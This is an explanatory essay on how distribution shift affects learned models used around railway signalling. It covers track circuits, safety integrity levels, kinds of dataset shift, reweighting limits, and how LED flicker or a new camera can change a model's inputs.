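# Distribution shift beyond a model's generalisation, with railway signalling as a case

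## Railway signalling and the learned models used around it

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Distribution shift is a difference between those examples and the data the model receives in use. The model can be accurate on equipment and places like those in its examples but wrong elsewhere, and its output may look much the same in both cases.

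Railways face distribution shift because a large network contains machinery from many decades and its owner replaces some of it every year. A wrong answer about whether a track is free can kill people. However, the equipment that keeps trains apart is still mostly conventional, so evidence about learned models on the railway comes from research projects and advisory tools. Accidents with conventional equipment provide further evidence, as do other fields where researchers have measured learned models more thoroughly.

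### One train through a junction

Train drivers cannot steer, so at a junction where a branch leaves the main line, the points determine the train's path. Points are movable rails that a motor unit (the point machine) pushes to one side or the other and then locks. A train can derail on points that have stopped halfway, so a separate contact indicates whether the rails have reached the end of their travel.

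The signaller also needs to know that the branch is empty, and on many lines track circuits supply that information. In the simplest kind, a battery or transformer feeds a small current into one end of an electrically separate section of track. The current runs along one rail, through a relay (a switch that an electromagnet holds closed) at the far end, and back along the other rail. As long as the current flows through the relay, the section counts as clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current takes that shorter path, the relay opens and the section counts as occupied.

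The interlocking sits between the signaller and the equipment and prevents anyone from setting signals and points for conflicting movements. When the signaller requests the branch route, the interlocking keeps the signal at red until it confirms that the points lie the right way, the track ahead is clear and no other train has a route across this one. Engineers write this logic for the particular layout, and other engineers can check it rule by rule.

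The driver sees the outcome as the signal's aspect, the indication it displays. A fast train needs more distance to stop than the driver can see, so a caution aspect at one signal usually warns of a red at the next. Signals also space out trains that follow each other on the same line. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off in this spacing, called the headway, because trains need a minimum interval for safety but every second beyond it wastes capacity.

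In-cab signalling moves instructions from the lineside to a display in front of the driver. The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows the driver how far and how fast the train may go, and an onboard computer applies the brakes if the driver exceeds either limit. The computer relies on data about the train, including its braking capability. According to *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a risk review by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the system cannot supervise speeds and stopping points safely if someone enters a braking capability better than the real one. The wrong input makes the system unsafe even though the equipment works and the calculation is correct.

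### Right-side and wrong-side failure

All signalling equipment sometimes fails, and railway engineers care most about whether it fails safely. They call a failure right-side if it leaves the railway in a safe condition, usually with a signal at red, and wrong-side if it leaves the system less safe, for instance when an occupied track shows as clear.

Engineers design track circuits so that a section counts as clear only while current keeps reaching a relay, because almost every ordinary fault interrupts the current. If the power supply fails or a wire breaks, the relay drops and the section counts as occupied even though no train is there. A complete break in a rail generally has the same effect. Signals and interlockings are also designed so that faults tend to stop trains, because a stationary train is nearly always safer than a moving one whose path nobody has confirmed.

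When a signal stays red, staff have to get traffic moving again using procedures the industry calls degraded working. ORR regards these procedures as vulnerable because they depend on people following instructions and communicating well, and have few engineering controls.

The principle does not cover every failure. Rust or crushed leaves on the railhead can insulate the wheels from the rails, and the track circuit then shows the track as clear while a train is standing on it. ORR now considers wrong-side failures such as this the main signalling risk in Britain because, although they are rare, a single one can let several trains continue towards danger. It cites the Clapham Junction collision of December 1988 as an example. It also suspects that the industry under-reports these failures. At many signal boxes, the signaller will notice that a track circuit has failed to detect a train only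 if they happen to be looking at the right part of the panel at the right moment. Newer systems can raise an alert when track circuits operate in an unexpected order.

### Safety integrity levels

European railway standards set numerical limits on how often dangerous failures may occur. Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, and each level corresponds to a band of tolerable hazard rates per hour. The bands below come from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Alstom, a train and signalling manufacturer. The last column converts the rates into years of continuous operation.

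| Level | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour and per function | About one hazardous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| 3 | from 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | from 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

The paper's example is the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking is at level 4 and the control of the vehicle doors is at level 3. The paper describes level 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, which fits only the strict end of the band. Each rate applies to a single function, so a network with 10,000 separate functions, each at 10⁻⁹ per hour, would have a hazardous failure about every eleven years on average.

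### Training data, test data and the assumption that joins them

Many of the learned models in railway research are classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. Suppose a railway records the motor current of its point machines at every movement, and engineers label each recording "healthy", "worn" or "obstructed". A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match most of the labels in this training data. The engineers keep back other labelled recordings, the test data, and count how many the finished model classifies correctly.

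For each input, a typical classifier computes one raw number per category, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and converts these into shares:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For any input, the classifier gives each category a share, with the shares adding up to one. It outputs the category with the largest share and uses that share as its confidence score. A score of 0.98 for "healthy" therefore means only that the classifier rates "healthy" far above "worn" and "obstructed", and the recording may not belong to any of the three categories.

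Using test results to predict performance in service assumes that the training, test and service cases are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution. If this holds, a model that misclassifies 1 per cent of 10,000 test recordings has a true error rate within about 0.2 percentage points of that figure, at the 95 per cent confidence level. This estimate does not apply to a make of point machine that never appeared in the data.

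The assumption can fail before a system enters service. Picard and colleagues, who worked on a camera system for reading signals, warn that training and test images easily get mixed when both come from video. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so a model trained on one frame and tested on the next can succeed through memorisation. They also require the data to be representative, meaning that key features have the same distribution in the sample as in the actual population, and they want the sample to match the situations the system will encounter in operation. A railway that meets this last requirement at the time of the test may no longer meet it a year later if it buys different equipment.

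Even where the assumption holds, ordinary accuracy falls far short of what the upper safety levels require. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put the usual accuracy target for AI models at 80 to 99 per cent. Accuracy is measured per case and a hazard rate per hour, so comparing them requires a conversion. If a model with 99 per cent accuracy makes 30 decisions an hour, then on the generous assumption that only one error in a thousand is dangerous, it makes 30 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 3 × 10⁻⁴, dangerous errors an hour. This is 30,000 times the upper limit for level 4.

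### Where learned models stand in 2026

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues state that the railway industry currently applies AI only to functions that are not safety-critical, and they attribute this to strict standards and regulations. Their September 2026 paper argues for wider use of AI, so they had little motive to understate its current use.

A survey published a month later, *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It finds no standard route for certifying a deep learning model, and attributes this to the models' non-deterministic behaviour and limited interpretability. The first reason is imprecise, since a trained network with fixed weights normally returns the same output for the same input. The second is closer to the difficulty, because nobody can read the network's rules and check them as they would an interlocking's. The survey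 also names deployment as the least documented part of its field, so the research literature is a poor guide to what is running on railways.

Maintenance is the clearest practical use, with sensors recording how equipment behaves and software looking for signs of a coming fault. ORR favours such monitoring because staff can avoid degraded working by repairing equipment before it fails. The Alstom paper cites neural networks that monitor track circuits and point machines in this way. Bloomberg's *Century-Old Signals Hold Back Advance of AI Trains in Germany* (2026) reports that a German ICE express carries about 1,000 sensors, which produce roughly a billion data points a day.

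A false alarm from a maintenance model leads to an unnecessary site visit. A missed fault will usually end in a right-side failure, because the track circuit still fails to red. This is less reassuring if the railway cuts back routine inspections because of the model's good reports, since safety then depends partly on a function that was classed as advisory.

Risk tools affect train operations less directly. Network Rail, which runs Britain's main-line infrastructure, uses one tool to assess the risk if a train overruns a given signal and another to estimate how often trains approach a signal at red. ORR does not describe either as machine learning, but a learned model could fill the same role without touching the interlocking, since the program estimates a risk and engineers decide where to add protection.

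Research on perception from the cab is more ambitious. A fully automatic train would need to spot a blocked track and read the aspects of any lineside signals. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) introduced the first benchmark suite for railway perception in April 2026, with challenges that include detecting tracks and objects. Researchers on self-driving cars have had a comparable suite, KITTI, since 2012. *RailVQA* (2026), a benchmark for automatic train operation, notes that AI has already made it possible to deploy a range of driving-assistance functions, but that serious incidents often stem from rare anomalies rather than routine conditions. Training data contain few examples of such anomalies.

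Driving assistance is compatible with the Alstom statement if the driver still decides. Some newer systems act by themselves. Telepolis.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja na torach. Nowy system odstrasza zwierzęta* reports that in Sweden, Alstom and the start-up Flox Intelligence are testing cameras that recognise animals near the line and trigger sounds to drive them off. The trial reached its second phase in April 2026. If the software misses an animal, the railway is no worse off than before the trial. Bloomberg also mentions Siemens Mobility trains that can leave a depot automatically and brake for obstacles, but does not say whether a learned model detects the obstacles or what safety level the detection meets.

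The nearest to an exception is a product for freight and industrial yards. Head Topics' *Rail Vision TrackScout* describes an obstacle detector from the firm Rail Vision with an optional link to the vehicle's controls. The link can trigger emergency braking when nobody acknowledges a critical warning. The article relies heavily on company material, so it is weak evidence for the seller's claim. If the claim is accurate, the product's deep learning can stop a train, but this is less authority than clearing a signal for one.

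### One network, about a hundred types of interlocking

The signalling equipment around these models varies widely. Deutsche Bahn's *Fakten zu ETCS und Stellwerken im Bahnbetrieb* (2024) describes the main types of interlocking in Germany. In a mechanical interlocking, staff use levers or cranks to move points and signals through wires and rods. An electromechanical interlocking has electric drives, but part of the setting process is still mechanical. Relay interlockings work electrically, and staff operate them with push or pull buttons. Electronic interlockings use computers. Digital interlockings are a further development that send their data over a network, so they don't need to be near the tracks they control.

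A table that Deutsche Bahn (2020) issued, with figures from its 2018 infrastructure report, gives the mix:

| Type | Number | Share of installations | Share of network controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 668 | 25% | 15% |
| Electromechanical | 298 | 11% | 7% |
| Relay | 1,234 | 47% | 43% |
| Electronic | 375 | 14% | 32% |
| Other, including digital | 61 | 3% | 3% |

The last two columns differ because newer equipment controls more track. Writing as head of Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company DB InfraGO, Nagl (2025) says in *Veraltete Leit- und Sicherungstechnik* that a mechanical interlocking usually controls a single station, while an electronic one controls up to 100 kilometres of line. He adds that half of all German interlockings are over 30 years old.

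*Aktueller Stand des Einsatzes digitaler Stellwerke* (2026), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, gives a much higher total of 4,135 interlockings, 255 of which the railway may not alter because of their age and corrosion. Construction cannot explain the increase from the 2,636 in the older table, so the two counts presumably define an interlocking differently. The table is therefore a guide to the mix of types, not to a trend. Bloomberg reports that nearly a fifth of the interlockings are mechanical and that the network contains around 100 different types. One interlocking, at Mühldorf am Inn in Bavaria, dated from 1899 and stayed in use until late 2025. At the end of 2025, ETCS covered 683 of the network's more than 33,000 kilometres, about 2 per cent.

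Replacement is slow but continuous. DB InfraGO's *InfraGO-Zustandsbericht Netz und Personenbahnhöfe 2025* records 52 new interlockings and about 1,900 new sets of points for that year, which is 1.4 per cent of the interlockings and 3 per cent of the points in the stock it reports. Some of this equipment will produce more training data than the rest. Nagl writes that many installations already contain sensors that help staff keep old technology going, but that today's interlockings largely rule out points that report their own faults. A maintenance model trained on whatever recordings the railway has may have learned a lot about some of those hundred types and nothing about others.

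## Training support and the kinds of distribution shift

A railway's existing recordings come from certain machines, places and seasons, and next year's will come partly from others. Engineers can correct for some of these differences with arithmetic, but others leave them with no information about how well the model works.

### Three ways a distribution can change

The joint distribution of the data, $P(x, y)$, gives the probability that input $x$ occurs with correct answer $y$. For a fault detector, $x$ might be the motor current during one movement of the points and $y$ the true condition of the machine. Distribution shift means that $P(x, y)$ differs between training and operation. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed this definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, calling it "dataset shift", after finding half a dozen other names for the same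 idea.

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each answer given the input. The second version starts from how common each answer is, $P(y)$, and then describes which inputs each answer produces.

Suppose a model predicts whether a train will stop before a red signal, using the train's speed, its braking capability and the gradient. A new timetable that brings faster trains causes covariate shift. The model receives high speeds more often, so $P(x)$ changes, but a train with a given speed, braking capability and gradient still stops where it did before, so $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same.

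Label shift is a change in $P(y)$ while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose 20 per cent of the point machines in the training data were worn, and a renewal programme cuts this to 2 per cent. Worn machines still produce the same currents, but a borderline recording that had a 50 per cent chance of coming from a worn machine now has only about an 8 per cent chance. A detector that ignores the renewal programme will raise too many alarms.

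Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. For example, if the railway tightens its maintenance limits, a movement of the points that lasts 5.5 seconds may count as "worn" where it used to count as "healthy". The model's old answer is then wrong, even though the recordings look the same.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie these definitions to cause and effect. Speed and gradient cause an overrun, so covariate shift fits that case naturally. In diagnosis the condition causes the measurement, as a disease causes symptoms, so label shift fits better. Their scheme also keeps label shift separate from concept shift. A definition of concept shift as any change in $P(y \mid x)$, like the one in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), would also cover label shift, because the renewal programme changed $P(y \mid x)$ for the borderline recording.

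A railway usually can't tell from its new recordings which kind of shift has occurred; it also needs to know what happened on the track. If high motor currents become more common and nobody has inspected the machines, more of them may be worn, or the timetable may require the heavier points to move more often. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift.

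Both factors can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this was rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) says only that a remedy for covariate shift alone or concept shift alone cannot handle the combination. The combination is probably not rare on a railway, where a new make of point machine can have its own current profile and maintenance limits.

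### Inside and outside the support

The training support is the set of inputs to which the process that produced the training data gives non-zero probability. This definition needs refining for continuous measurements, because any exact value, such as a current of 4.1937 amperes, has probability zero. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use the standard refinement, in which an input belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has positive probability.

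A shift can change only the proportions within the training support, as when a railway that has always had two makes of point machine buys more of one. It can also put probability where the training process had none, as when the railway buys a third make. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, list four relations between the training and operating supports. They may be identical, the training support may be wider, the operating support may be wider, or the two may overlap only in part. Retiring a make of machine leaves the training support wider, which is harmless. Renewal programmes normally replace an old make with a new one, which produces partial overlap.

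Fang and colleagues define support over pairs of inputs and answers, so an unprecedented fault also falls outside it. They give the example of a class with several subclasses, some missing from the training data. In railway signalling, a detector may have learned "obstructed" from stones between the rails without any examples of packed ice.

Covariate shift cannot be distinguished from concept shift outside the support of the training distribution. Covariate shift requires $P(y \mid x)$ to be the same in training and operation, but Chen and Xia point out that probability theory fixes $P(y \mid x)$ only where the training distribution puts some probability. Elsewhere, any value is equally consistent with the training distribution. A recording from a new machine still has a true diagnosis, but that diagnosis comes from knowledge of the machine, and the training data cannot confirm it.

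Chen and Xia address this by pairing each operating input with nearby training inputs and comparing the correct answers across the pairs. They then bound the operating error using the training error, the distance between the paired inputs and the distance between their correct answers. The bound requires that the model's output and the error measure change only gradually as their inputs change. Estimating it takes labelled data from both training and operation, but a railway that has just installed a new machine has few labelled recordings of it.

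### Reweighting

When only the proportions have changed, old test results are still useful. The tool is the density ratio,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{operation}}(x)}{p_{\text{training}}(x)}$$

which is 2 for an input that occurs twice as often in operation as in training, and 0.5 for one that occurs half as often. Write $\ell(x)$ for the model's expected error at input $x$. Its average error in operation is then

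$$\int \ell(x)\,p_{\text{operation}}(x)\,dx = \int \ell(x)\,w(x)\,p_{\text{training}}(x)\,dx$$

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, so engineers can estimate it from the test recordings they already have by multiplying each error by its weight. They can use the same weights to retrain the model with more emphasis on inputs that have become more common. This assumes that $\ell(x)$ has not changed, which holds under covariate shift. Fang and colleagues use a ratio over pairs, $w(x, y)$, which also covers changes in the answers, but estimating it requires labelled operating data.

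The method can be weak even inside the support. Suppose a type of machine supplies 1 per cent of the test recordings but half of the recordings in operation. Each of its recordings has a weight of 50, so in a test set of 10,000, only 100 recordings determine half of the estimate. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) describes this as a general problem, since density ratios tend to have a high maximum and high variance, and so require many samples. The ratio is also usually unknown, and *Mandoline* (2021) notes that it is difficult to estimate when inputs have many dimensions.

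Reweighting fails for inputs outside the training support, because the denominator of the weight is zero and there is no test recording to apply the weight to. Fang and colleagues prove that reweighting gives the exact operating error when the training support covers the operating support, and that otherwise it always underestimates that error, because the sum leaves out every error on the missing inputs. For a safety engineer, underestimating the error is worse than overestimating it.

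Fang and colleagues illustrate the problem with red and blue points in a grid of four squares. The training data cover the two squares on the left, the operating data cover all four, and the method also receives one labelled point from each square. Ordinary reweighting works well for one arrangement of the colours and fails completely for another. A method that trains only on the left-hand squares succeeds on the right only if the same rule holds there, and reweighting cannot test whether it does. Their improved method handles both arrangements by adding the labelled points from the right-hand squares to the training data. It therefore needs new labelled data, though two points were enough in this toy problem.

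### Three types of point machine

A hypothetical fault detector shows how much the difference matters. In its training and test data, 70 per cent of recordings come from type A machines and 30 per cent from type B. It misclassifies 1 per cent of A recordings and 4 per cent of B recordings, so its test error is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%. The railway then changes its equipment to a mix of 40 per cent A, 40 per cent B and 20 per cent of a new type C.

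| Type | Share in training | Share in operation | Weight | Error rate | Contribution to operating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | 1% | 0.4 points |
| B | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 4% | 1.6 points |
| C | 0% | 20% | undefined | unknown | 0 to 20 points |

If A and B machines behave as they did before, they contribute 2.0 percentage points of error. Type C adds nothing if the detector is always right about it and 20 points if it is always wrong, so the total error is between 2 and 22 per cent. Reweighting the old test data gives 2.0 per cent, the lowest value in that range. If the railway had moved to half A and half B instead, the same calculation would have given a reliable estimate of 2.5 per cent.

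Collecting a million more recordings of A and B would give a more precise estimate of the 2.0 but leave the 20-point range as wide as before. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*. They show that for any set of three or more candidate rules, there is a training distribution, which can have infinitely many possible examples, on which no learning method is reliable. For every method and sample size, at least one rule in the set, if it is the true one, makes the method's operating error exceed a fixed level at least half the time. They also show that enough samples guarantee a low error if the training support covers everything and the set of candidate rules is finite.

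The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but type C may not be one of them. A detector that is wrong about every C recording would be unusual, and staff would soon notice it calling healthy machines faulty. But even a total error near the bottom of the range can include a serious failure. If 2 per cent of C recordings show a fault and the detector calls every C machine healthy, the total error is only 2.4 per cent, yet the detector has missed every fault on the new equipment.

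Engineers can narrow the range by making an assumption that connects C to the other types or by labelling some C recordings. If they have reason to believe, perhaps because of a shared motor or gearbox, that the detector's error on C is at most twice its error on B, the total is at most 3.6 per cent. If the detector classifies 300 representative C recordings correctly, its error on C is below about 1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and the total lies between 2.0 and 2.2 per cent. But those 300 recordings would contain only about six faults, and detecting all six is still compatible with missing nearly 40 per cent of faults on C.

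*Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar real case. Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, all at Alstom, trained a classifier on labelled movements from a single point machine, of a type called MJ, on a test bench. They ran it on 58,407 movements of 28 MJ machines in a working metro. It flagged 178 as obstructed or suffering from friction, and experts confirmed all of them. They then applied the same classifier to 13,119 unlabelled movements of a different type of machine, EbiSwitch. It flagged 21, and an expert confirmed these too.

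The assumption connecting the two types is that their power curves have the same shape: a peak as the rails start to move, a steady stretch, and another peak at the end. The 21 confirmed faults support this, since a classifier that had learned only quirks of the MJ machine would probably have raised some false alarms. But Ci and colleagues list the miss rate for EbiSwitch as not available, because in a working railway they cannot know about anomalies they failed to detect. The MJ miss rate of 0.12 per cent comes from the test bench. The claim that the method works on any technology is therefore well supported for the alarms it raises, but how many faults it misses remains an open question.

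### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose two neighbouring railways use a signal aspect that looks the same but means different things on each side of the border. A model trained on camera images from one side receives the same $x$ on the other, but the correct $y$ is different. This is concept shift, and no method can detect it from the image alone. Adding the country to the input turns the same event into a move outside the support, because the combination of this image and that country is new.

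In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) discuss a similar but easier case, in which a car built for Europe encounters a Chinese road sign. They place the sign outside the car's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to operate. The foreign aspect is also outside the ODD, but unlike most Chinese signs, it has no visual feature that suggests this.

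Snow that appears in 0.5 per cent of the training images is inside the support. In a week when 60 per cent of images show snow, those images get a weight of 120, and reweighting is legitimate if imprecise. Hodge and colleagues treat a rare sign differently. If a model fails to learn the sign from the few images available, they count it as out of distribution (OOD) for the model, although it lies within the ODD. Both descriptions are useful, because support indicates what the training process could have produced, but a model may still have learned part of it badly. The training sample may also miss part of the support altogether. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 10,000 independent examples. For this reason, an OOD input is better defined as one that the training distribution would never or almost never produce.

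A broken sensor can cause more than one kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues list sensor faults under covariate shift, with examples such as blurred cameras, loosening mounts and software that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit. This fits a blurred image of a red signal, because the correct answer is still red. It doesn't fit a current sensor that has frozen and keeps reporting the last healthy movement while the points are jammed, because the input is familiar but its correct answer has changed. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) separates noise from failures so severe that the image loses its meaning, which leaves no correct answer to find. A railway should repair a faulty sensor, whereas a new sensor that works properly calls for new training data.

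Someone might also deliberately change an image's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model reads red as green. The correct answer is the same as before, so by the formula this is covariate shift. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from ordinary covariate shift by the malicious intent behind it, and *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) observes that researchers rarely call such images OOD. The distinction is useful in practice because an attacker looks for the model's weaknesses, and will look again after retraining, while weather and new equipment don't depend on them. The altered image may still be within the training support. If random camera noise could produce the same pixels, the image's training probability is tiny rather than zero, and the density ratio exists but is extremely large.

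### The objection from high dimensions

All of this assumes that it is unusual for an input to fall outside the training data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that nearly every new input does. They define "outside" using the convex hull of the training sample, the smallest convex region that contains all its points. In two dimensions, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A model interpolates when a new point falls within the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

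For points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that new points fall inside the hull only if the sample is larger than about $2^{d/2}/d$. At 100 dimensions this is roughly 11 trillion points, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. They found the same pattern in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they picked 10 of a trained image network's internal features at random, 90 per cent of test images fell inside the hull. The share was 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30. Since such networks perform well anyway, they conclude that extrapolation in this sense does not predict failure. Guérin and colleagues further conclude that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in distribution.

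The result is sound, but it concerns the hull of a sample, whereas support is a property of the process that generated the sample. In the theorem, every new data point comes from the same ball as the old ones, so it is inside the support even if it is outside the hull. A data point can also be inside the hull but outside the support, as when type A railway points take about 3 seconds to move, type B take about 7, and a new machine takes 5.

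Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the result. He compressed the 128 internal features of small image networks to between 4 and 8 numbers while preserving the networks' accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images lay inside the training hull, but closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make points falsely appear to lie inside a hull. When they used standard methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions, many corners appeared to lie inside the hull of the others, although none does. Bonnasse-Gahot's hull result is open to this doubt, and it comes from two simple image collections. His finding about closeness is more useful to engineers because it doesn't depend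 on where anyone draws the boundary.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) adds a category that suits equipment changes well: hyperpolation, or generalising in a direction where the training data never varied. For example, if every training machine ran on the same supply voltage, the recordings contain no trend in voltage to extend to a machine on another voltage. A recording at 35 degrees would require only extrapolation if the training recordings covered 0 to 25 degrees, because temperature varied in the training data.

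High dimensions do cause problems for support itself, but in a different way. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied comparisons between treated and untreated patients, where the two groups must overlap much as training and operation must. They show that each added feature makes it harder to keep the density ratio within fixed limits. Unless the features are strongly correlated, the average difference between the groups has to shrink towards zero as features are added. When features are independent, their ratios multiply, so if each of 100 features makes an input just 1.1 times as likely in operation as in training, the combined ratio is nearly 14,000.

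Support therefore depends on which features are chosen. If the input includes each machine's serial number, every newly installed machine is outside the support, even one otherwise identical to its neighbour. If the input is only the duration of the movement, a type C machine may be indistinguishable from a type A. D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap in a short summary is enough if the summary captures everything that distinguishes the two groups. For a fault detector, the diagnosis must also depend on the summary in the same way for every type of machine. Otherwise, discarding the type turns a visible move outside the support into a hidden concept shift.

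The effect of a shift also depends on the task. A new design of signal head may not affect a model that only locates signals but may greatly affect one that reads their aspects. Shifts can be gradual. When Guérin and colleagues progressively brightened ordinary photographs, their classifier's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38, with no obvious point at which the images moved outside the distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) accordingly leaves the definition of the distribution to the application.

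For point machines, this means specifying which measurements indicate a fault and then checking that they still do so on each new type. Ci and colleagues made such a choice in their preprocessing, which removes differences between technologies and keeps the shape of the curve. Inspecting a random sample of the EbiSwitch movements that their classifier classified as healthy would begin to test that choice, although the sample would have to be large because faults are so rare.

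## How new equipment changes the inputs

A learned model receives measurements of the railway, and these depend on the equipment as well as on what is happening. In symbols,

$$x = h(s, e, c)$$

where $x$ is the model's input, $s$ is the true state (a yellow aspect, say, or jammed points), $e$ is the equipment in that state, and $c$ is the sensor, including its position and settings. The correct answer depends on $s$. If the railway replaces $e$ or $c$, the same state gives a different input.

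New equipment may produce an input unlike anything in the training data, which a monitor may be able to detect. But the input may also match one that the old equipment produced in a different state. This is a concept shift, and it can't be detected from the input alone. LED signals can produce such false matches.

### LED signals and short exposures

When railways renew light signals, they often replace filament lamps with light-emitting diodes (LEDs). A filament glows because it is hot, and it stays hot through the brief dips in an alternating supply. An LED has no stored heat to keep it lit, so if its supply pulses, its light pulses too. People can't perceive a hundred pulses a second, but a camera with a short exposure can photograph the lamp while it is dark.

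Harb, Rébéna and colleagues (2020) had to account for LED flicker when collecting *FRSign*, a dataset of French railway signals filmed from a train. Most of the signals used LEDs on a supply that pulsed at 100 hertz, or once every 10 milliseconds. Shorter exposures would make steady lamps appear to blink in the recordings, so the team set the exposure to at least one full cycle. The problem therefore occurs on a working railway, but they give no figures for how often it does or how much it would harm a model.

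They also don't say how long the lamps are lit in each cycle, so the following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a lamp is lit for 2.5 milliseconds in every 10, and a camera exposes for 1 millisecond at a random moment. The exposure catches some light only if it starts while the lamp is lit or up to a millisecond before, a window of 3.5 milliseconds. It misses the lamp entirely the other 65 per cent of the time. For a lit time $a$, a cycle of length $T$ and an exposure $\tau$, the general formula is

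$$P(\text{miss}) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{T - a - \tau}{T}\right)$$

An exposure of 5 milliseconds misses the lamp 25 per cent of the time, and one of 7.5 milliseconds or more never misses it. An exposure of 10 milliseconds, which is a full cycle, also collects the same amount of light whenever it starts.

Combining several frames helps less than it would if their timing were random, because cameras take frames at regular intervals. With random timing, five frames in a row would all miss the lamp 12 per cent of the time. The cameras that Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues (2023) used for *OSDaR23*, a dataset from Hamburg, recorded ten frames a second. A 100-hertz lamp completes exactly ten cycles between consecutive frames at that rate, so every frame would show it at the same point in its cycle. With a short exposure, it would be dark in all of them or in none. If the lamp ran at 100.1 hertz instead,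 that point would shift slowly from frame to frame, and the lamp in the example would seem to go out for 6.5 seconds in every ten.

False blinking matters in France because blinking aspects have their own meanings. Steady green means go and blinking green means slow to 160 km/h, so a model that mistakes steady green for blinking green causes a right-side failure, slowing the train unnecessarily. Steady yellow warns that the next signal is red. Harb and colleagues rank it as more restrictive than blinking yellow, so mistaking it for blinking yellow is a wrong-side failure.

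A program might classify a lamp as blinking if it is missing from 30 to 70 per cent of recent frames. This rule could work well on filament lamps, but it would also misclassify a steady LED that is missing from 65 per cent of frames. A program that also used the order of the frames might distinguish a steady LED from a blinking lamp, as long as the false blink had a different rhythm from the real one.

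Lengthening the exposure, as Harb and colleagues did, prevents the problem but blurs nearby objects, because a train at 100 km/h moves 28 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, ten times as far as in 1 millisecond. In bright sun the image may also be overexposed unless the camera has a darker filter or a smaller aperture. LEDs probably change the recorded colours too, since they emit narrower bands of light than a filament behind coloured glass, but Harb and colleagues do not compare the two kinds of lamp.

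### A new camera on the same train

Harb and colleagues filmed with two cameras whose specifications show how replacing a camera can change the images. One has 3.2 million pixels, each 3.45 micrometres wide, and the other has 2.3 million, each 5.86 micrometres wide. With the same lens, a signal's image is the same physical size on both sensors, so it is 1.7 times as many pixels wide on the sensor with smaller pixels.

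The difference in pixel size matters at train stopping distances. According to Harb and colleagues, a ten-car passenger train travelling at 100 km/h needs about 500 metres to stop. At that range, with a hypothetical 50-millimetre lens, a lamp 20 centimetres across is about six pixels wide on the finer sensor and between three and four on the coarser. The smaller image may still be within the training support, since the finer camera would show the lamp at the same size from 850 metres. But the image's sharpness and noise, and the lamp's surroundings, would differ from those in the training images.

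The new camera's pixels also have nearly three times the area of the old one's, so they gather more light. An automatic exposure control would probably shorten the exposure in response. The flicker that engineers had eliminated with the old camera could then return, even though nobody had changed the signals.

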